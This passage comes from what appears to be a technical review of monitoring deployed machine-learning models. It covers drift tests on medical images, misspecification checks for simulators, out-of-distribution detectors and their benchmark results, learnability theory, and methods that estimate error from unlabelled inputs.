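In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test of these methods. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the disease appeared, from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They combined features from an autoencoder with the outputs of their model for detecting 14 conditions, and compared batches using the MMD.

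The test detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect changes in patients and that hospitals should monitor inputs as well. The result is less encouraging for an operator who wants the alarm to replace a check on the model, because the alarm went off without any measured loss of accuracy.

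However, the stable average doesn't prove that the shift was benign. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3 percent, while scores for some individual conditions moved more. They also warn that a model may classify a new disease as normal, and a score computed over a fixed list of conditions would not count that error.

Sensitivity depended heavily on which group of patients increased. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30 percent. The researchers could not explain the pattern. They first suspected that increases in rare groups are easier to detect, but an increase in inpatients, who were the majority, was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients. Larger batches also made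 the test more sensitive. When the researchers increased the share of men, the test raised an alarm at a 40 percent increase with 4,000 images, but its p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

The experiment by Badea and colleagues shows why a test on a model's internal features can raise an alarm when its predictions have not changed at all. They took two public chest X-ray classifiers that represent each image as 1,024 numbers, h, and compute 18 outputs from these with a final linear layer:

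z = W · h + b

In each classifier, the matrix W effectively responds to only 11 independent directions, and the other 1,013 have no effect on any output. Badea and colleagues shifted the features of every image by the same amount along one of these 1,013 directions, using three sizes of shift in each classifier. An MMD test on the main components of the features raised an alarm in all six cases, while a test on five of the outputs raised none. Across 30 ordinary image changes, such as blur, rotation and lower contrast, the feature test raised an alarm 97 percent of the time and the output test 52 percent.

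The size of the change in outputs predicted harm better than the change in features when harm was measured by the Brier score, which penalises inaccurate probabilities. But a feature-based measure ranked best at predicting losses in AUROC, so the results do not support monitoring only outputs. Both classifiers had also fallen short of the minimum quality that the researchers had set in advance for these images, and the researchers make no claim about clinical safety.

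Evidence from live use is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation and only nine included one in live production.

### Testing simulators against real data

Scientists who work with simulators already use two-sample tests to look for misspecification. In simulation-based inference, a researcher runs a simulator many times with different settings and trains a neural network to infer the settings from the results. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Simulation-Based Inference* with a thrown ball. They draw 1,000 throwing angles from a prior distribution, which describes the angles thought plausible in advance, and simulate how far each throw goes in a variable wind. Given a measured distance, such as 13 metres,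 the trained network returns the range of angles that could have produced it. If no angle in the simulator can reproduce the real throws, the simulator is misspecified and the network's answer may be badly wrong.

To check for this, a researcher can compare simulated with real data. Deployment monitoring uses the same method, but there both samples are real inputs, so a difference shows that conditions have changed, not whether the model is correct. In simulation-based inference, the reference sample comes from the model, so a difference is direct evidence against the simulator or the prior. An ordinary classifier does not model the distribution of its inputs, so no difference between batches of inputs can be evidence against it in this way.

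Even for a simulator, the test result depends on which features are compared. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Huang, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of fitting a normal distribution to skewed data. No normal distribution can match both the mean and skewness of the data, but one may match the mean and variance perfectly, even though the model is just as wrong.

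Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, let a network learn the summary. During training, they add a penalty that pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard normal distribution. They then compute the MMD between the summaries of simulated and real data. They simulate many groups, each with as many data sets as the real group, and set the threshold at the MMD that only 5 percent of the simulated groups exceed.

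The length of the summary affected what the test could detect. In a problem with two unknown averages, a summary of two numbers exposed a wrong prior but missed errors in the noise and in the spread of the simulated data. A summary of four numbers exposed all of them. The longer summary also made the inferences more fragile. Errors that the two-number network missed did little harm to its estimates, but the four-number network, which detected them, gave worse estimates.

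Their largest example is a model of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany. They removed one part of the model at a time and tested whether the full model's simulations differed from those of the reduced version. With a single simulated epidemic, the test's power was 99.8 percent when the effect of public interventions was missing, 79 percent when the reporting process was missing, and 63 percent when the stage in which people carry the virus was missing. With five epidemics, it was close to 100 percent for all three. The test did not detect misspecification on the real German data from March and April 2020, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the model was well specified for that period. This conclusion is too strong, because the real data cover only one epidemic, and the test would then miss the absence of the carrier stage more than a third of the time.

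A larger MMD often accompanied larger errors. In a model of human reaction times, Schmitt and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the responses with fast guesses. The MMD rose from 0.45 to 2.68, and the gap between the network's answers and those of a slower, more reliable method rose from 0.25 to 2.66. Contaminating the data with slow responses raised both figures by less. But MMD did not track error as closely in another experiment, where a network learned to infer handwriting style from the digits 0 to 4 and then received the digits 5 to 9. All five new digits gave a high MMD and large errors, but 9 had by far the highest MMD, 5.7, and the smallest error.

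A two-sample test can miss mild contamination that still makes estimates worse. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) uses an MMD test to decide when to correct an estimate for outliers. In samples of 100 observations, Khoo and colleagues replaced some points with outliers and moved these progressively further away. The error grew at first and then dropped suddenly. They attribute this to false negatives, because the test missed the nearer outliers and triggered the correction only once the outliers were far enough away.

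Even a strong alarm may have a harmless cause. Zhou, Radev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Simulations and Observations*, compared six simulations of galaxy formation with images from a large sky survey. They scored each real image by how well it fitted the simulated ones and set the cutoff so that 5 percent of simulated images would fall outside. Between 29 and 58 percent of the real images fell outside, depending on the classifier that produced the scores. They conclude that all six simulations are misspecified, but caution that a high out-of-distribution fraction need not mean that the physics is wrong. They had placed every simulated galaxy at the same distance from Earth, while the real ones lay at many distances, so the simulations lacked the smaller images that more distant galaxies produce and would have raised an alarm even if their physics had been perfectly accurate.

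## Out-of-distribution detectors on single inputs

A two-sample test works on a batch, so the model has usually acted on hundreds or thousands of new inputs before the test can raise an alarm. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input as it arrives. If the score is unusual compared with those of validation inputs, the system can withhold the model's prediction or pass the case to a person before anyone relies on the prediction. For example, a hospital could send a scan with an unusual score straight to a radiologist.

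A single input carries little information about a small shift. Suppose a feature is normally distributed and a detector flags the highest 5 percent of values. If the mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the detector flags 6.1 percent, but you can't tell from any individual flag that anything has changed. A detector also misses a change in the mix of familiar inputs. The diagnostic model discussed earlier made more errors when borderline patients became more common, but each of those patients resembled many in the validation data. Detectors are meant for inputs that are unusual on their own, such as a photograph of an airplane sent to a classifier for cats and dogs.

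### The main scores

Most detectors reuse numbers that a neural-network classifier computes anyway. The last hidden layer represents the input as a list of numbers, its features h(x). The output layer turns these into one number per class, the logits f₁(x) to f_K(x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x))

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A low MSP means that the classifier spreads its probability over several classes, which is a reason to suspect that none fits.

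The MSP depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 5 give a maximum probability of 0.993, and so do logits of 2 and −3. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), keeps the overall size as well:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x))

The first pair of logits has an energy of −10.0 and the second −2.0. Training lowers the energy of the training examples, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input.

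Other scores use the features. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from the input's features to the nearest class average μ_c, measured relative to the usual spread:

D²(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes. If the features usually vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another, a displacement of 5 units adds 0.25 to the score if it is in the first direction and 25 if it is in the second. A newer version of the score first scales every feature vector to length 1.

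The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) avoids this assumption by measuring the distance from an input's features to those of its k-th nearest training example. The operator must store the training set's features and search them for every request.

The last approach needs a separate generative model that learns the distribution of the inputs. The model assigns each input a likelihood p(x), and the detector flags inputs with low likelihood.

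### Thresholds and error rates

A score becomes a detector once the operator sets a threshold. Operators usually choose one that lets 95 percent of held-out in-distribution inputs pass. This requires no OOD examples, but it means the detector flags 5 percent of in-distribution inputs.

The false-positive rate at 95 percent recall, or FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs that pass as in-distribution when the threshold is set to pass 95 percent of in-distribution inputs. "Positive" here means in-distribution, so a false positive is a missed OOD input, not a false alarm. The AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input is scored as more familiar than a random OOD input, which is 50 percent for an uninformative score.

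A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many OOD inputs. Suppose the scores of in-distribution and OOD inputs are normally distributed with the same spread, and their means are two standard deviations apart. The AUROC is 92 percent, but the FPR@95 is 36 percent, so a threshold that accepts 95 percent of in-distribution inputs also accepts 36 percent of OOD inputs. If one input in a hundred is OOD, 10,000 inputs will produce 64 correct flags and 495 false alarms at that threshold.

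### Benchmark results in 2026

Researchers usually test detectors on classifiers for ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and take OOD images from collections of other things. They call these near or far depending on how closely they resemble the familiar classes. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives the FPR@95 of three of the standard scores on far-OOD images, using a widely used older network, ResNet-50:

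| Score | iNaturalist (plants) | Textures | OpenImage-O (mixed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 43% | 61% | 50% | 51% |
| Energy | 31% | 46% | 38% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74% | 43% | 72% | 63% |

Mahalanobis distance is the best of the three scores on textures and by far the worst on the other two kinds of input. An operator who doesn't know what kind of strange input will arrive can't tell from these results which score to choose.

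Newer methods do very well on far-OOD images. *TINS* (2026), a detector that compares images with words, misses 0.21 percent of the iNaturalist images but 61.68 percent of those in SSB-hard, a near-OOD set.

The hardest current test uses photographs mislabelled in ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from the ImageNet-1k validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as one of a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. For the most accurate classifier, using the best detector for each set, the FPR@95 ranged from 1.2 percent (on plants) to 48.2 percent on existing sets, and was 65 percent on the new photographs. The lowest FPR@95 on the new photographs for any of the eight classifiers was 64.4 percent.

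Models that match images to text did somewhat better when Rozumnyi and colleagues gave them a list of things that resemble each ImageNet class without belonging to it. The best of them missed 51 percent of out-of-distribution images with a list written by a language model, but 6 percent with the true names of the 522 missing classes, so detection was fairly easy when those classes were known in advance.

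By the definitions used here, these photographs are not a shift, because they were part of the validation sample. Benchmarks of this kind call a photograph "out of distribution" if its label is not on the list of classes, but such a photograph can still be a normal part of P.

Some detectors use OOD examples for fitting or tuning as well as testing. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors on some OOD images and tested them on others. When both sets of images came from the same collections, a linear detector on ImageNet features reached an AUROC of 98.9 percent. On a collection left out of the fitting, it reached 91.7 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for a score that used no OOD data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the fitted detector dropped from 94.5 to 74.7 percent, below the 80.8 percent for the score that used no OOD data. Lee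 and Kang conclude that most of the reported gain comes from recognising particular datasets, but they found no harm in choosing a single constant on a designated validation set.

### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring rules cannot solve the underlying problem, which is that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes from each other. Its probabilities measure uncertainty about which class is correct, and its features describe the input in the respects that helped to tell the classes apart. Neither was designed to indicate whether the input came from another distribution.

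In one experiment, a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. The network didn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from vehicles, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 53.7 percent, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of OOD images, to estimate how much of the error comes from the features. An operator could not do this in advance. Even for the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear rule might remove some of it. More of the error came from features irrelevant to the task. Keeping only the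 most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average, but with one network the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and plants.

The uncertainty scores fail in two ways. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right and the classifier spreads its probabilities across labels. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. Classifiers were also as confident about striped textures as about familiar images, and all the uncertainty scores performed about as well as chance on these textures. Across 14 classifiers and three OOD sets, 66.5 percent of OOD images passed the MSP threshold.

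The same happened with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3 percent of the time on familiar data. At least 95 percent of sentence pairs based on image captions passed as familiar. This is weaker evidence against detection than it may seem, because those pairs pose the same task with the same three possible answers, so the model could have been right about many of them.

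Li and colleagues also tried the usual remedies:

- Hybrid scores, which combine features with logits, helped on textures but did not consistently beat the simpler scores elsewhere.
- Outlier exposure adds OOD images to the training data and penalises confident predictions on them. It improved detection on most sets of new classes, but accuracy on altered images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10 percent.
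- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how far the models that fit the data disagree. More training data reduces the disagreement, and in their experiment it made detection worse.
- An extra class for "anything else" worked only when the new inputs resembled the examples in that class. A network that learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", could reject bottles but not hamsters.
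- Larger models and more varied data did help. The share of ImageNet-OOD images that passed the MSP threshold was 83 percent with a small network and 56 percent with the largest.

The best 2026 figure for ImageNet-OOD, from Rozumnyi and colleagues, is much lower, at 18.8 percent. However, their classifier had also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Li and colleagues had already noticed a sudden improvement in networks with this training, so part of the progress is probably due to the test images no longer being unfamiliar to the classifier.

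### Why likelihood is not enough

A generative model might seem to avoid the problem, since it estimates p(x) directly. But the probability that an input is OOD depends on a ratio. By Bayes' rule,

p(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of the in-distribution data. An input can be rare under p(x) and rarer still under any plausible alternative. Li and colleagues give the example of a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed can make every dog look a hundred times stranger than any cat, which is no help in finding things that are neither.

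A better model of the data can even be a worse detector. In another example from Li and colleagues, familiar and OOD inputs are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The correct model scores −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although OOD inputs are mostly positive, and its AUROC is 85.5 percent. A badly wrong model whose mean is far below zero scores larger values as more suspicious and reaches 92.1 percent. Choosing such a model requires knowing which side the OOD inputs will come from. Li and colleagues found the same effect with real images when they deliberately worsened a model of ImageNet features and it detected ImageNet-OOD better.

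Some researchers instead measure typicality, which means checking whether an input belongs to a region that holds much of the probability. In a normal distribution over 1,000 independent coordinates, the centre has the highest density, but almost every sample lies about 32 standard deviations away from it. A point at the centre is therefore very atypical in its distance from the centre, but typical in the average of its coordinates. The operator has to decide which of these properties matters, and that again requires some idea of what the OOD inputs will be like.

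### Ranking errors instead of strangers

The critique matters less if the operator only wants to catch wrong predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel designed the MSP for both purposes, and tested whether it ranked misclassified inputs below correctly classified ones and whether it separated out OOD inputs. A photograph of several objects is a false alarm for an OOD detector, but it may be an input that a person should check. The ranking can be useful even though, as they warn, the probabilities are misleading when taken at face value. That is also a problem for anyone who averages the probabilities to estimate an error rate.

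This reply turns some false alarms into useful warnings, but it doesn't address the other half of the critique, which concerns inputs that are both unfamiliar and confidently misclassified. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence it gave real trucks. Ranking predictions by confidence would put these errors among the safest.

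### Unfamiliar and wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would stop. They paired each of three image collections with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with familiar images changed by effects such as blur or extra brightness, and three with adversarial images. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect detector. They tested every pairing on two network designs, for 54 tests in all.

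When the OOD images came from new classes, the perfect detector stopped a median of less than 93 percent of the errors. The rest were mistakes on in-distribution images, which it correctly let through. When the OOD images were altered or adversarial, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

For example, in their brightness tests, one network classified 93.7 percent of the original images correctly, but only 55.2 percent after a large increase in brightness. With 10,000 images of each kind, it would make 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the bright ones. A perfect detector would reject every bright image, which would stop 88 percent of the errors but also discard 5,520 correct predictions.

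Such tests overstate the detector's benefit if OOD inputs are rarer in practice. Suppose 1 percent of inputs come from new classes and the network still misclassifies 6.3 percent of the rest. Of every 10,000 inputs, the network gets 100 wrong because no available label is right, and about 624 wrong through ordinary mistakes. A perfect OOD detector would catch only 14 percent of these errors.

A model can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly, so Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by the errors they catch, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. Existing OOD scores can be used unchanged, but a different one may work best. Among the six monitors they compared, one that looked unremarkable as an OOD detector caught the largest share of errors. They raised that share from 75 to 77 percent by leaving misclassified training images out of the data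 the monitor used to define normal inputs.

Errors on familiar inputs matter less to an operator who wants to preserve the validation guarantee, because the validation score already includes them. If a detector removed every input that did not come from P, and the relation between input and outcome had not changed, the error rate on the remaining inputs would be the validation rate. Such a detector would also remove many inputs that the model would have predicted correctly, and it may not be possible to build one.

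### When detection is possible

Suppose first that the supports of the two distributions (the regions where inputs can occur) overlap, so some inputs can come from either one. Any detector will sometimes misclassify these inputs. In the example with means of 0 and 2, if both kinds of input are equally common, the best possible rule flags every input above 1 and errs 16 percent of the time.

Learning that rule is a further problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls detection learnable if some method, given only in-distribution examples, approaches the performance of the best available rule as the number of examples grows. The paper proves that detection is generally not learnable when in-distribution and OOD inputs overlap. The best rule accepts most inputs in the overlap if OOD inputs are rare and rejects most of them if OOD inputs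 are common. The training data contain no OOD inputs, so a method cannot learn from them which case applies.

If the supports don't overlap, a rule without errors exists, but it may be impossible to find. Suppose there are a million possible points, with familiar inputs spread evenly over half of them and OOD inputs over the other half. A hundred training examples identify a hundred familiar points but don't show which of the remaining 999,900 are familiar. Fang and colleagues proved that even then, detection is not learnable in general for families of rules with limited complexity, a class that includes most neural networks of a fixed size. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere.

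The earlier theorems required one sample size, fixed in advance, to be enough for every distribution under consideration. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call this uniform learnability in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They also consider a weaker definition, non-uniform learnability, in which the method may collect more examples for some distributions than for others, as long as it eventually stops.

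The weaker requirement doesn't help if the only assumption is that in-distribution and OOD inputs have separate supports. For any detection method, there is provably some pair of distributions on which its expected error is at least α(1 − α), where α is the share of OOD inputs. If 10 percent of inputs are OOD, this minimum is 9 percent, only slightly below the 10 percent error from accepting every input. The result also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when OOD detection is learnable.

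With one further assumption, however, several of the negative results become positive:

| Assumption, in addition to separate supports | Learnable if the sample size can vary? | Learnable with a fixed sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width between the supports | Yes | If familiar inputs lie in a region of bounded size |
| A limit on how sharply either density changes | Yes | If familiar inputs lie in a region of bounded size |
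| Familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | No |

If there is a gap between familiar and OOD inputs, so that no OOD input lies within a distance τ of any familiar one, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training examples fill the familiar region. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and threshold τ, so the theorem gives a condition under which a detector already in use is sound.

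The condition is hard to meet, partly because the operator must know τ without having seen any OOD inputs. It can also require an impractical number of examples, since a grid with ten steps along each side has 100 cells in two dimensions and 10³² in 32 dimensions. Finally, the gap must exist in the features the detector uses. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, even though no photograph of a dog is also a photograph of a cat.

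## What unlabelled inputs can reveal about error

An operator who knows that the inputs have changed still has to determine whether the model has become worse. Labels would show whether it has, but they often arrive too late, so researchers have tried to estimate the new error from unlabelled inputs and the model's outputs. All their methods assume something about how outcomes relate to the new inputs, and a short theorem shows why they must.

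### One set of inputs, two error rates

An operator with unlimited data could know the joint distribution P(x, y) from validation and the exact distribution Q(x) of the new inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even this operator can work out an arbitrary classifier's error on the new inputs only if that knowledge also determines Q(y | x), the new relation of outcome to input.

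Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and two different relations between inputs and outcomes, A and B, both fit everything the operator knows. A classifier that predicts the outcome less likely under A than under B, wherever they differ, makes more mistakes if A is true than if B is true, and the operator can't tell which is true. Estimating the error of any classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor for the new inputs.

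Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves. Suppose a blood marker averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in patients with a disease, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Suppose also that one patient in ten has the disease at validation. The best rule diagnoses the disease when the marker exceeds 2.10 and is wrong for 7.0 percent of patients. After release, the distribution of the marker becomes an equal mixture of the two curves.

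This could be label shift, with the disease now affecting half the patients. It could also be covariate shift. Perhaps doctors have begun to refer people because their marker is high, and a patient with a given value is as likely to be ill as before. The two explanations have different consequences:

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 26% | 50% |
| Chance of disease at a marker value of 2 | 45% | 88% |
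| Error of the rule | 13.7% | 27.9% |

Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly. If the operator tolerates an increase in error of 10 percentage points, the shift is benign under one explanation and harmful under the other.

Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier, but a sign error in their derivation hides some exceptions. For example, if half the patients had been ill at validation and the rule's threshold had been halfway between the groups, its error would have been 15.9 percent both before the shift and after it, under either explanation. But an operator can't assume such symmetry.

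Either assumption lets the operator estimate error. Under covariate shift, the operator can reweight the validation mistakes by the density ratio q(x)/p(x), provided that every input possible under Q is also possible under P. Under label shift, the operator can instead weight them by the ratio of each outcome's new frequency to its old one, inferring these ratios from the mix of inputs. Each estimate is generally wrong if the other assumption holds.

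### Counting low-confidence predictions

Other methods assume something about the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

1. Score each validation input by the model's confidence. The score can be the largest class probability or the negative entropy, Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is near zero when one class has almost all the probability and lower when the model spreads it out.
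2. Find the threshold t at which the share of validation inputs that score below t equals the validation error rate.
3. Score the new inputs in the same way.
4. Take the share that scores below t as the estimate of the new error rate.

If a model errs on 5 percent of 10,000 validation inputs, t lies just above the 500th lowest score. If 900 of the next 10,000 inputs score below t, the estimated error is 9 percent.

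The 500 lowest-scoring inputs may not be the 500 mistakes. For example, if 300 of them are mistakes and 200 are correct predictions, another 200 mistakes lie above the threshold. The estimate is still accurate because the two groups of 200 cancel out, and it stays accurate after a shift as long as the two groups remain equal in size.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with several simpler estimates, after rescaling each model's logits so that its confidence matched its accuracy at validation. One alternative takes the average confidence as the accuracy. Another trains the same network twice with different random settings and takes the share of inputs on which the two copies disagree as the error rate. The average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, was:

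| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC (negative entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural variants | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

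Living-17 and Nonliving-26 merge ImageNet's classes into broader ones, so researchers can train a model on some kinds of animal or object within each class and test it on others. ATC was the most accurate of the three in every row, but its estimates were off by 11 to 18 points on kinds that were not in training. An operator who wants an alarm when the error rises by 5 points can't use an estimate that is typically off by 18. New kinds of input are also a common reason for monitoring.

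A toy model that Garg and colleagues analyse helps explain both the successes and the failures. Each input has two features. One always points to the right class, with a strength spread evenly between, say, 0.2 and 2.2. The other has strength 1 and points to the right class in 90 percent of cases and the wrong one in the other 10 percent. The classifier adds the two and is more confident the further the sum is from zero. When the second feature is misleading, the classifier is wrong whenever the reliable feature is weaker than 1, which is 40 percent of the time, so its overall error is 4 percent. The ATC threshold falls at a distance of 0.4 from zero.

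If the misleading cases rise to 50 percent, the true error and the ATC estimate both become 20 percent. Garg and colleagues prove that the two always match in their model when only the share of misleading cases changes. But suppose the reliable feature also weakens, so that its strength never exceeds 0.6. The classifier is then wrong in every misleading case, with the sum at least 0.4 on the wrong side of zero. The true error is 50 percent, but the ATC estimate is zero because the classifier is now confident in its mistakes. This happens even though the relation between features and class has not changed and every new input could have occurred at validation.

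### Disagreement between plausible models

An operator can compare the deployed model's predictions with those of other models that fit the training data equally well, rather than rely on one model's confidence. These models have to agree where training data were plentiful but can differ elsewhere, so rising disagreement suggests that the training data provide little support for the deployed model's predictions.

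In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a three-stage monitor called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring).

The developers train a neural network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution over the logits for each input, instead of a single set of logits. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability. Each random draw from the distributions gives an alternative set of predictions.

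To calibrate, the developers draw many batches of inputs from held-out validation data. For each batch, they generate many alternative sets of predictions, measure how often each set differs from the deployed model's predictions, and record the highest rate of disagreement. These maximums show how high the rate usually gets when the input distribution has not shifted.

After deployment, the operator computes the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90 percent of the recorded values. This requires no labels, retraining or access to the training data, so a hospital that can't keep patient records on every device that runs the model can still use it.

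Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on two image collections where models are known to do worse than at validation. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs that researchers collected to imitate CIFAR-10. Camelyon17 contains microscope slides of lymph nodes from several hospitals, which stain and scan them differently. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the methods detected the shift in these shares of trials:

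| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Ensemble of networks | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Black-box shift detection | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |

Detectron also relies on disagreement, but it must retrain networks on the original training data for each batch it checks. On CIFAR-10.1, black-box shift detection did no better than chance, while both disagreement methods detected most of the shifts with only 50 images. D3M was erratic on a small set of heart-disease records, where its detection rate with 50 patients averaged 69 percent with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs.

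They also used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on admissions before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later half-years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while the other methods did so more often. A second model, trained on adults aged 18 to 52, became much less accurate as the share of older patients grew, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives. This is the behaviour an operator wants, but the evidence comes from one benign shift and one harmful shift, and every method detected the older patients easily.

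The theory behind D3M relies on strong assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues assume that a fixed rule determines every label, that the rule belongs to the class of candidate models, and that it stays the same after deployment. If the model then gets worse, at least one candidate, the true rule, must disagree with the deployed model more often than before.

The reverse step, from disagreement to harm, is weaker. Their proof assumes that the total variation distance between the old and new inputs is at most κ, and that disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error allowed at validation. No shift can meet both conditions, because a distance of at most κ means that the probability of any event, including disagreement between the two models, can change by at most κ. An alarm therefore shows only that the deployed model may be wrong about the new inputs. When two models disagree about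 a yes-or-no question, one of them must be mistaken, but it may be the alternative model.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the test cannot detect some harmful shifts, however many inputs it is given. It misses a shift if the candidates already disagree with the deployed model as much at validation as any of them does afterwards, which is more likely when the deployed model is poor.

The assumption that the true rule is among the candidates causes the most trouble for a misspecified model. In the earlier example, developers fitted lines and cubics to 1,000 noisy examples of a parabola on [0, 1]. If they repeated this with fresh data, the cubics' predictions on [1, 2] would vary with a standard deviation of about 2.4, which a disagreement monitor would detect. The lines' predictions would vary by only 0.12, although they would all miss the curve by about 1.2. Disagreement reveals errors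 that come from too little data, but not an error that every candidate shares because the model has the wrong form.

### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

Another approach is to make the same change to old labelled data and measure the effect on the model. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2026) studies this for a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose recorded listening falls sharply. Subscribers may have lost interest, in which case more will leave. Or the software that combines the data tables may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case their behaviour hasn't changed.

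To reproduce a real loss of interest, an analyst can give inactive subscribers more weight in the old data. To reproduce the software fault, the analyst can lower the recorded activity of old subscribers and keep their labels. A technique called optimal transport does roughly this, by pairing each new record with an old one and borrowing its label. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and compared the estimated with the actual F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that combines missed leavers with false alarms. The average errors were:

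| What happened | Assume no change | Reweight old data | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers lost interest | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Tables failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was true, but did worse than assuming unchanged performance when its assumption was false. This is the blood-marker problem in practice, because the cause of the recorded features cannot be determined from the features themselves.

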